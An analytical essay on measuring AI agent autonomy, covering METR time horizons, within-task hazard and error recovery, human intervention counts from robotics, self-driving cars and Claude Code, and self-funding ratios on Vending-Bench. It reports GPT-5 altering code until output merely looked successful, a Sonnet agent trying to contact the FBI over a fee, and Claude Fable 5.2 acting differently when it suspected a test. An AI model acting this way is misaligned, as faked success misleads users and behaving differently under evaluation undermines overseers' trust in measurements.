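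Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, given a suitable mixture of task difficulties. GPT-5 is below that threshold, with an 80% horizon 0.18 times its 50% horizon. Testing on more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not rule out any of the three possibilities.

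Researchers disagree about how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower the success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice METR's published figures for recent models. They suspected that Moss had overstated the variation by treating guesses of how long tasks take humans as if they were measurements. A task listed at one hour that really takes four will look unusually hard for its length.

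### Running the same task again

Repeated runs give much better evidence, because the task's difficulty stays fixed. METR found that GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If all the tasks in that range had been equally hard and the hazard had been constant, six independent runs would have agreed on fewer than 7% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous across all of METR's tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success had depended only on the model and the task's length. So tasks of equal length clearly differ in difficulty for a given agent.

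The hazard could also change within each task. Zhao checks this by comparing the chance that one run of a task succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require the agent to survive two hours in total. The curve for "both runs succeed" should therefore match the single-run curve at twice the task length. It matches at less than twice the length if the hazard rises during a task, and at more than twice if the hazard falls.

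By the same logic, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, but none of the ten gave a clear result when Zhao used only the tasks that people had been timed on. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard either. The apparent fall that changed Ord's mind is probably in large part a mixture effect, but the data don't establish how the hazard really changes over a task.

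More practically, repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the others, while a second has a 50% chance of passing each task. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but if each task is run five times, the first agent passes all five runs on half the tasks and the second on only about 3%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore reports the share of tasks on which every run succeeds alongside the average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar actions each time and whether its costs stay steady. An agent that passes every run can still do badly on both measures, which makes it harder to audit and to budget for.

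### When a longer task makes its first steps harder

All of these calculations treat the first hour of a ten-hour task as if it were a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption by giving chains of arithmetic to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats with the next entries. It did 100 such chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. The first 24 steps of each chain were the same at both lengths.

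The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. In a replication, it failed on 1.8% of attempts at steps 19 to 24 when the task ended there, and on 13.4% when the task continued. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop, with its success rate on the first 48 steps falling by 31.5 percentage points when the task had 96 steps.

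Zhao also found that Qwen3-8B got all 48 steps of the 48-step task right about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if the risk of error per step had stayed constant within each run. In at least some runs, then, errors became more likely in the second half. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

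These results come from small models doing arithmetic without tools, and an agent debugging software gets feedback that these models didn't. Still, the restart result suggests that breaking a long job into short ones may keep the hazard low, provided that someone or something checks the work at each break. If a person does the checking, withdrawing them would raise the agent's error rate even if they never corrected anything.

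Benchmarks could test this on real agent work by recording whether a run is still on track at fixed checkpoints, as Zhao recommends. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) already follows agents for up to 20 of their own steps and estimates the hazard at each one, which is the chance that an agent that has not yet ended the episode does so at that step.

### What recovery does to the horizon

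So far every error has counted as a failure, but agents often fix their own mistakes. Suppose errors arrive at an average rate λ per hour of human task time, and the agent repairs a share *r* of them, its recovery probability. Errors that it doesn't repair then arrive at the rate λ(1 − *r*). If one of those is enough to ruin the task, the chance of success is:

S(*t*) = e^(−λ(1 − *r*)*t*)

Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon:

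T₅₀ = ln 2 / (λ(1 − *r*))

For an agent that makes two errors an hour, the horizons are:

| Share of errors repaired | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 0.50 | 42 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0.90 | 3.5 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 0.95 | 6.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 0.99 | 35 hours | 11 hours |

Raising the recovery rate from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the horizon, because the share of errors left unrepaired falls from 10% to 5%. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 would lengthen the horizon by only 11%. A small increase in the recovery rate can therefore make an agent much more independent if it already repairs most of its mistakes.

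The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Errors arrive at the same rate throughout the task, regardless of how many came before.
- The chance of repair is the same in every task and at every point in it.
- Repairs take no time.
- A single unrepaired error ruins the task.

Relaxing the third assumption changes the results only a little. If each repair takes the equivalent of six minutes of extra work, during which the agent can make new errors, the 6.9-hour horizon falls to about 5.6 hours. Raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 still almost doubles the horizon. The fourth assumption is too strict for work that earns partial credit. If the second assumption fails, and an agent recovers well in some tasks and badly in others, the result is another mixture of half-lives like the one in the table of hard and easy tasks.

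*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence against the first assumption. Its experiments gave language models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make a mistake when their context, the text they were working from, already contained their own earlier errors. Limits on handling long texts didn't fully explain this. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

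The finding means that λ could rise even when *r* is high, because an agent that fixes a mistake may still have the mistake in its context. A scaffold that removed failed attempts from the context might help, although the agent could then repeat them.

Sinha and colleagues also show why small improvements at each step matter. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no recovery, has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the share of errors left unrepaired would increase the number of steps as much as halving the error rate.

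So a time horizon doesn't show how well an agent recovers from errors. Under this model, GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes implies about 0.3 unrepaired errors per hour. The agent might make 0.3 errors an hour and repair none, or make 3 and repair 90%. Ord took the constant hazard as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes, but an agent that repairs a steady 90% of its errors also has a constant hazard.

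### Noticing, undoing and asking

To recover from an error, an agent has to at least notice it and then undo it or work around it. If *d* is the share of errors that the agent notices and *u* is the share of noticed errors that it can repair, then the share of all errors that it recovers from is *r* = *d* × *u*. An agent that notices an error it can't repair may stop and ask a person.

The table compares two agents that each make two errors an hour. The last column assumes that the agents always ask a person about the errors they can't repair, and that the person always solves the problem.

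| | Errors noticed (*d*) | Noticed errors repaired (*u*) | 50% horizon alone | 50% horizon with a person to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 90% | 2.4 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Agent B | 85.5% | 100% | 2.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

METR would give both agents the same time horizon, but a withdrawal test applied to the horizon gives a ratio of 0.34 for agent A and 1 for agent B. Agent A loses about two thirds of its horizon when the person leaves. Agent B is no better at working alone, but its horizon stays the same because it did not detect when it needed help. Someone who checked B's work without being asked could still catch the errors it missed.

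Agents may be worse at noticing their errors than at recovering from them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research results from the original code and data. The agents passed 93% of the time on average, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. No agent's confidence seemed to separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones any better than random guessing. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence was low would therefore interrupt people over correct work, and would be no more likely to ask about a wrong answer than a right one. This is a harsh test of noticing, because an agent may have already fixed its more obvious errors before answering.

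The same agents sometimes noticed a problem but couldn't fix it. Some runs timed out while the agent made one failed repair after another, which the study calls "spiraling". Such an agent has a high *d* and a low *u*. Asking a person after the third failed attempt would probably have saved a lot of computing time.

Testers can measure repair more easily when they cause the fault themselves. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests recovery from timeouts, limits on how often an agent may call a service, incomplete responses, and changes in data format. A timeout normally comes with an error message, so it mostly tests *u*. An incomplete response can look complete, so the agent has to notice the fault first. Neither fault is quite like an agent misunderstanding its task, because then nothing outside the agent has gone wrong and the same misunderstanding may spoil its checks. Testers could imitate a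 misunderstanding more closely by giving an agent half-finished work containing a known mistake, though an agent may notice other people's mistakes more easily than its own.

Whether an agent's error can be undone also depends on where the agent works. A programmer can restore deleted code from a saved copy, but nobody can unsend an email, and reversing a payment may need a person at the bank. A recovery rate measured in a test environment, where almost everything is reversible, could overstate how often an agent would recover in work that involves emails or payments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports include recovery success and "time to safety". Time matters because an agent that corrects every wrong trade a day later would have a perfect *r* but could still lose a lot of money.

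Stopping to ask is the hardest of the three to score. A user in tdko's thread described giving coding agents a task that rested on a false assumption, such as displaying information that didn't exist yet at that point in the program. GPT-5 would work for a long time and change the code until something looked like success "if you squint". Claude Sonnet 4.5 would generally stop and ask what the user meant. The user preferred Sonnet's behaviour but suspected that it would lower the model's score in METR's tests, where nobody is there to answer.

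## How often people have to step in

Outside a test, someone is usually there to answer an agent's questions. Counting how often that person has to step in is an obvious way to measure how much help the agent needs. Roboticists were making such counts about twenty years before coding agents became common, and they ran into most of the problems that AI companies now have with their own counts.

### Robots and their operators

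In 2003, NIST and several other US agencies began work on ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework for rating the autonomy of drones, bomb-disposal robots and similar machines. It has three axes: the complexity of the machine's mission, the difficulty of its environment, and its independence from humans. The human-independence axis uses measures that testers can time or count, such as the share of the mission an operator spends interacting with the machine, how often the machine requests help, and how much of the planning it does itself. The scale runs from remote-controlled machines to ones that need almost no interaction.

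Measuring human help separately from the difficulty of the mission and the environment makes it easier to avoid mistaking an easy job for independence. A robot vacuum cleaner may need no help for days, but its mission is simple and it works in a living room. METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can handle with no human help during the task. Usage data are harder to interpret because the difficulty of the work and the amount of help change together.

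Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured the human side in units of time. Their *neglect tolerance* (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. To measure it, an operator instructs the robot and then leaves it alone while someone records how well it does. This is a withdrawal test with a stopwatch. *Interaction effort* (IE) is the time the operator then needs to get the robot working properly again. Together they give the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up:

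Attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

The inverse is the *fan-out*, the number of such robots that one person can run at once:

Fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE = 1 + NT / IE

Suppose a warehouse robot works well for 9 minutes after each instruction and then needs 1 minute of attention. It takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator can run ten of them. Doubling the neglect tolerance from 9 to 18 minutes raises the fan-out from 10 to 19, and so does halving the interaction effort from 1 minute to 30 seconds. A better screen for the operator can therefore raise fan-out as much as a better robot.

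Ten is the maximum, though, because the formula assumes that the robots need attention in perfect rotation. If the working spells and repairs vary randomly in length, some robots have to wait while the operator deals with another, and on average about 7.5 of the ten are working rather than 9. Fan-out can also rise without any improvement in the robots, because accepting worse performance lengthens the measured neglect tolerance.

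### Why miles per disengagement misled people

The best-known count of interventions comes from self-driving cars. California required companies testing cars with a safety driver to report every disengagement, meaning each time the software failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Each year, journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, which is the number of miles driven in autonomous mode divided by the number of disengagements.

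In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Google's sister company Waymo with 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements, in about 108,000 miles. If disengagements happen at random, that is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. Baidu's cars may well have needed help more often than Waymo's, whose figure was much more certain because it was based on 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles.

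Companies also chose where to drive. A car in central San Francisco meets far more cyclists and double-parked vans per mile than one in a quiet suburb. A company could improve its figure by moving its tests to easier streets, and one that moved to harder streets to learn faster would appear to be getting worse.

The counting rules varied even more than the routes. Apple's 2018 report works out to about 1.1 miles per disengagement, because Apple counted nearly every takeover for part of the year. That summer it started counting only "important" disengagements, and its figure for the remaining months was about 2,000 miles, an increase too large to come from better driving alone.

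People wanted to know how often the car would have crashed if the driver had done nothing. Google estimated this in its first report, which covered driving up to November 2015. Its drivers had taken over for safety 69 times. Google replayed those moments in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. A simple count of takeovers includes the other 56 as if they were equally necessary. It also gives a company a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which is dangerous. And once a company removes the driver, its disengagement count falls to zero even if remote staff still help the car out of trouble.

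### How long Claude Code works between messages

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured something close to neglect tolerance by timing the turns of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

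The figure then fell slightly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this changed the mix of users, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The figure can therefore change even when the agent doesn't. Its growth before January was also smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that rising trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

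Turn length also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic sells a faster mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. If writing text filled a 45-minute turn, the faster mode would cut it to 18 minutes, although the agent would do the same work with the same amount of help. Splitting the work among several subagents also shortens turns.

The fan-out formula roughly shows how much a person gains from longer turns. If a user needs 30 seconds to read the result of a 45-second turn and type the next request, the fan-out is 1 + 45/30, or 2.5. If a 45-minute turn needs 5 minutes of checking, the fan-out is 10. But longer turns usually leave more to check. If checking takes 6 minutes for each hour the agent works, interaction effort is always a tenth of neglect tolerance, and the fan-out stays at 11 however long the turns get. To supervise more than 11 agents, the person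 would have to check faster or check less.

Data from Anthropic's own staff come closer to measuring how often people need to step in. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The rise in success is a good sign, because interventions could also fall if people let the agent fail. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and employees of the company that makes the tool are not typical users.

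Use has kept growing since then. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 reports average Claude Code use of 20 hours a week. How people supervise the agent matters more as use grows, but hours of use don't show how often people had to step in.

### Approving more and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they do so more than 40% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users are less involved, because they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

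Both numbers can rise because people start correcting the agent at a different point. A new user sees each action before it happens and can reject a bad one, so they have little reason to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval has to stop the agent in the middle of its work to correct the same mistake. Approvals therefore fall and interruptions rise, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

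Counting interruptions per turn adds to the effect. In Anthropic's data, new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users interrupt 9%. Suppose a new user's turns average 10 actions and an experienced user's average 30 (both averages are invented). The new user would then interrupt once every 200 actions and the experienced user about once every 333, so the experienced user would interrupt a larger share of turns but less often per action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more to correct.

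Data from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the agents' tool uses on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. This is probably because people don't want to approve several hundred steps one by one, rather than because agents need less help with harder work.

Interruptions are only half of the stops, since the agent can stop too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons:

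| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on without it | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
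| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These reasons differ a lot in what would happen if nobody were there. An agent without a password would be stuck, but one that stops to offer a choice of approaches could choose one itself, though perhaps not the one the user would have liked. People also sometimes interrupt the agent because they already have what they need or because their requirements have changed, not because it needs help or has made a mistake. An intervention rate that counts all of these will overstate how much the agent needs people. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions and may fail to stop when it should.

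### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI tries to measure success and intervention together, using the tasks its research staff give to coding agents. The study groups these tasks by how long a person would need to do them. An AI classifier estimates that time and judges whether the agent succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

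Suppose agents succeed at 60 out of 100 tasks, and people step in during 35 of those 60. Treating the 25 unassisted successes as P(0) gives a withdrawal ratio of 25/60, or 0.42, but this assumes that all 35 interventions were necessary. If none were, the ratio would be 1. Google could narrow this range for its cars by replaying the takeovers in simulation. A company could do something similar with coding agents by saving a copy of the project at each intervention and letting a second run continue from there without the intervention.

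OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), without anyone stepping in, agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
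| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kinds of tasks that researchers delegated also changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from people getting better at choosing tasks for agents. The choice of routes causes the same problem in self-driving car data, but here it can happen without anyone trying to make the results look good, because people naturally learn what an agent can do and give it more of that work.

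An average over all this work hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a model once it is trained. A training run produces a steady stream of numbers to check, while a change to inference code probably has to keep everything else working and running fast. An OpenAI team that mostly watches training runs could leave its agents alone far more than a team that writes inference code, even with the same model and scaffold. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote in the September data.

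The company also compares how long agents run with how long people work. Before June, the agents' total in its research organisation was below the people's. In mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. By October, The Rundown AI reports, the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, which is about 46 hours, or roughly two agents running around the clock. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once.

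Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out only counts robots that are performing acceptably, so 5.7 is not a fan-out. An agent that spends all night making the wrong repair adds as much running time as one that does useful work. Cost also includes both kinds of work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and Udinmwen puts the top of the range at $23,000. These figures show that people are starting far more agent work than they could do themselves, and presumably more than they could read.

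Two other pieces of evidence are more informative about how much people and agents depend on each other. OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents seem to have replaced some of the help that people gave each other. And when OpenAI surveyed 101 people in the autumn, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. This is a hypothetical withdrawal test of how much people depend on agents, rather than how much agents depend on people. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak measurements, but a similar question about losing the engineers would be worth asking too.

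Anthropic has published a different measure from OpenAI's. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person may step in several times without changing the figure. Anthropic weighted tasks by human working time and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

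### Human hours needed to reach a fixed result

Usage data is hard to interpret because people choose which tasks to use AI for. An experiment can remove that choice by giving people a set of tasks, letting them use AI on a random half, and comparing the times. METR ran one on experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed them down by about 20%. It began a larger one that August, but the design broke down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

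The developers who did take part held back some of their jobs. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, because it might be assigned to the condition without AI. Leaving out such jobs makes AI look less useful than it is. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how much time they spent on each job. Lower pay probably also changed who took part, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

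In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a design that avoids several of these problems. All participants do the same task with AI, but each is randomly assigned a model. The task was to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and each participant had eight hours of *active* human time. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The newer model therefore cut the active human time needed for that result by 45%, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

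Unlike a count of interventions, active human hours have a consistent unit. The measure also has a natural end point, because a fully independent agent would need zero human hours to reach the result after receiving the task.

The speed-up depends on which result METR picks as the target. Suppose participants with Opus cut the script's run time from 60 minutes to 30 in their first four hours, then spend another four getting it to 28. If participants with Fable reach 30 minutes in 3.5 hours and 28 minutes in 4.4, Fable is only 1.1 times as fast to the 30-minute target but 1.8 times as fast to the 28-minute one. A single job also can't show how the result would carry over to other work. METR describes the study as a pilot, and it would be more useful as a measure of independence if some agents also attempted the job with no human time.

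### Why agents do worse at work than in tests

The horizons in METR's tests have reached days, while OpenAI's researchers see their agents fail at more than half of tasks that take a few hours. Naam estimates that the best models would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale at the start of September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

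The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, and run METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

Each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratio implies. The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's recent trend.

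Impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections he has heard, could explain why the two horizons grew so differently. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, but researchers sometimes ask for things that can't work, or describe them too badly for anyone to understand. If 30% of the tasks delegated at OpenAI were like that, even a perfect agent would succeed only 70% of the time, so it would have no 80% horizon. On the tasks that could succeed, the same data would give a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours in March and 5.7 hours in October. The 30% is invented, but the example shows how easily impossible tasks can distort an 80% horizon measured on ordinary work. The low success rates still matter, because a person who can say "this won't work, here's what you should do instead" is providing something that the agent isn't.

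People also supervise work more closely when mistakes would be more serious. A failed run in METR's suite wastes only some computing time. But a researcher whose agent is about to start an expensive training run with the wrong settings will step in straight away, and the task then no longer counts as unassisted, even if the agent would have caught the mistake a minute later. A record of unassisted successes therefore understates what agents could do on the tasks people care about most. Some of the gap also exists because agents do worse on messy tasks, as METR found, and that part is a real limit on ability.

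People's choices about what to delegate can raise or lower the figures. Suppose a job would take a researcher 3 hours, and writing it up for an agent and checking the result takes 30 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the job by hand. Delegating then saves time on average whenever the agent's chance of success is above 17% (30 minutes divided by 3 hours). A sensible researcher will therefore delegate many jobs that will probably fail, and will try harder ones as agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. Researchers also raise the rate by keeping back jobs they consider hopeless. Nobody can tell from the success rate alone which effect is larger.

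Epoch AI's test avoids some of this, because Epoch gave the models its own staff's work instead of waiting to see what people would delegate. Hong reports that even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capability, fell short of the employee standard. So delegation habits can't be the whole explanation. But that standard is high, and a draft that falls short of it could still save someone a day of work.

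The gap is real, but its size depends heavily on the success rate at which people measure it. The 40-hour work week that news reports gave for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times the 2.2-hour horizon in the table, but only 7 times the 5.7-hour horizon that excludes impossible tasks. Naam's ratios of 133 and 177 come from the 80% success level, where a modest share of bad requests shortens the horizon most. The internal figures are still the better guide for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with their work, because their requests will be imperfect too.

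### Reading the code instead

Cihon and colleagues' code inspection doesn't depend on which tasks people delegate. An inspector reads the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that controls what the agent may do and when it must ask, and scores the agent's possible impact and the oversight that people keep. This is cheap, and it's safe even for an agent that nobody would want to run as an experiment. It can also reveal a permission that the agent has never used, such as the ability to delete a database, which wouldn't show up in logs.

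Inspecting the code can reveal human involvement that doesn't show up in run-time data. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool uses by its customers' agents had a person involved in some way, but it sees only the requests that reach its models. If a customer's software sends every result to an employee for review, Anthropic may never know. An inspector with access to that software would find the review step in a few minutes.

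Code that requires human approval doesn't show how carefully people review the requests. Two companies can run identical code that requires approval for every action. In one, an engineer reads each request and rejects one in twenty. In the other, someone approves 500 requests a day without reading them. An oversight score based only on the code would be the same for both agents, but removing the engineer would change the work, while removing the other person would change only how long it takes.

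## How much of its own running cost an agent can earn

An agent that nobody has to correct still needs somebody to pay for it. The self-funding ratio measures how much of that bill the agent could pay itself:

Self-funding ratio = income the agent earns unaided / full cost of running it

Income here means what remains of the agent's sales after the direct costs of making them, such as goods, advertising and refunds. The full cost of running the agent has three parts:

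- inference, the computing that runs the model, which most people buy from an AI company
- hosting and tools, such as a server, an email account and a search subscription
- the human labour of setting the agent up, supervising it and cleaning up after it

If the ratio of an agent's earnings to its running costs is 1, the agent covers its costs, and at 0.5 someone else pays half of them. Savings can hide a low ratio for a while. An agent that costs $100 a week and earns $60 will last 25 weeks if it starts with $1,000.

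### The price of an hour's help

Suppose an agent runs an online poster shop. In a typical week it earns $100 after paying for printing, postage and advertising. Inference costs $45, and hosting and tools cost $15.

| Costs counted | Cost per week | Self-funding ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, hosting and tools | $60 | 1.67 |
| The same, plus one hour of human help at $50 | $110 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus 20 hours of set-up spread over a year | $129 | 0.77 |

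The shop appears to make $40 a week, but it loses $10 a week if the owner's hour of work is counted as a $50 expense. The owner might spend that hour unlocking the payment account or calming an angry customer. If the owner works for free, the shop's accounts don't include this expense.

Even the full price of the hour of human help can understate what it is worth. If the payment company would have frozen the account without that help, the agent's unaided income is zero, and so is its ratio. Pricing the help makes more sense when the agent can buy it from its own income. Andon Labs is a startup that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to study what goes wrong. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an arrangement like this, in which agents made all the business decisions for seven vending machines in the offices of AI-related companies and could ask the startup's staff to help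 with ordering and restocking for a fee. If the fee were below the real cost of that work, the difference would still be a hidden subsidy.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent could search the web, email wholesalers and check its balance, and it sent a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. A language model wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

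Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and still finished with $476, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day. GPT-4o mini's average of $582 is therefore weak evidence that the model could earn anything.

Collapses typically began with a small mistake. In one run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't stock the machine. It decided to close the business, and when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Other runs failed because the agent lost track of its orders or mostly stopped acting. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's context filled up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

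Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. *AutoVend* (2026) reviews similar tests that other groups have since built around online shops and a supermarket.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September. The last column below subtracts the starting $500 from the balance and divides the rest by what the AI company charges for the run:

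| Model | Average final balance | Inference cost per run | Gain divided by inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | 18 |

Runs have also become more consistent. Andon Labs reports a spread of ±$1,074 for Astra, or 7% of its balance, although the spread for Claude Opus 5 is ±$2,094, or 19% of its $11,182 balance. The best score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. It could rise much further, since the designers estimate that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000.

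GPT-6 Sol's ratio of 134 doesn't mean that it could pay for 134 copies of itself, partly because the simulation restocks the machine for free. If a person were paid $30 an hour to restock it for an hour twice a week, the labour would cost $3,120 a year. GPT-6 Sol's ratio would fall from 134 to 4.3, and Opus 5.5's from 18 to 2.4. Most of GPT-6 Sol's advantage would disappear because labour, which costs the same for both, would be the largest expense.

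Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on *Vending-Bench 2* in November. The model recalled details of the simulation from the paper about it, and when a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low rank may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do with real customers.

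### Real shops

In 2025, Project Vend put Claudius, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff handled the stock. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the first phase lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. The article also says Claudius found unusual items on request, such as Dutch speciality foods.

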